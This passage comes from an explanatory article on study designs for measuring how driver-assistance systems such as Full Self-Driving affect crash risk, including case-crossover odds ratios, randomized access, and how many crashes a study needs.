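If 120 pairs are of the first kind and 100 of the second, the odds ratio is 1.2. This design needs records only for drivers who crashed, so it costs much less than following everyone. Researchers have already used it to study glances. According to the National Academies, matching each crash with comparable driving lowered the odds ratio for long glances from 2.1 to 1.6 in the 100-Car data but hardly changed it in SHRP 2.

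Both designs can miss effects that last after the system is off. Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Full Self-Driving for years. According to Carscoops, he bent down to pick up his phone, mistakenly thinking the system was on, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. A comparison of miles with the system on and off would count this as a crash in manual driving if the system had been off for long enough beforehand, although he probably wouldn't have bent down if he had never used it.

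Randomly assigning access would address both this problem and confounding by indication. A carmaker could give a free year of partial automation to a random half of the owners who don't have it, then count all crashes in both groups, whether or not the system was on. Drivers could still choose to use it when tired without biasing the result, because both groups would have about the same number of tired drivers. Counting crashes per car instead of per mile would also capture the risk from any extra trips people took because of the system.

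### How many crashes a study needs

Crashes are so rare that even a well-designed study can easily be too small. Suppose a study covers equal numbers of manual and automated miles, and r is the crash rate with the system on divided by the rate with it off. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

crashes needed in manual miles ≈ 7.85 × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²

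The number needed in automated miles is r times as large.

| True effect of the system | Crashes in manual miles | Crashes in automated miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% more crashes | 80 | 120 |
| 20% more | 430 | 520 |
| 10% more | 1,650 | 1,810 |
| 2.7% more (the hypothetical case with less fatigue) | 22,000 | 23,000 |

NHTSA found no relationship between use of the system and crashes or near-crashes in its study of loaned cars, which is unsurprising given that there were only 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. The new AAA Foundation study could cover about 4 million miles if its drivers average 12,500 miles a year. At the SHRP 2 rate, they would have about 120 crashes with injury or property damage, enough to detect only a very large effect.

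Including near-crashes would provide more events to analyze, but they can't fully replace crashes. In a near-crash, someone reacted in time, so counting near-crashes may understate the danger of inattention. In the National Academies analysis, having one's eyes off the road for the whole six seconds multiplied the odds of a crash by 13.2 but the odds of a near-crash by only 2.8.

A study that randomly assigned the system would need even more crashes, because drivers would use it for only some of their miles. If they used it for 40% of their miles, a 20% higher crash rate while it is on would raise their overall crash rate by only 8%. Detecting that increase would take about 5,300 crashes across the two groups. At two crashes per million miles, each group would need about 100,000 cars for a year.

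That is far too many for a university but manageable for a large carmaker that can switch features on remotely. Tesla already has more than enough crashes on record to detect a 20% difference, but it lacks a comparison in which drivers are randomly assigned the system instead of choosing it.
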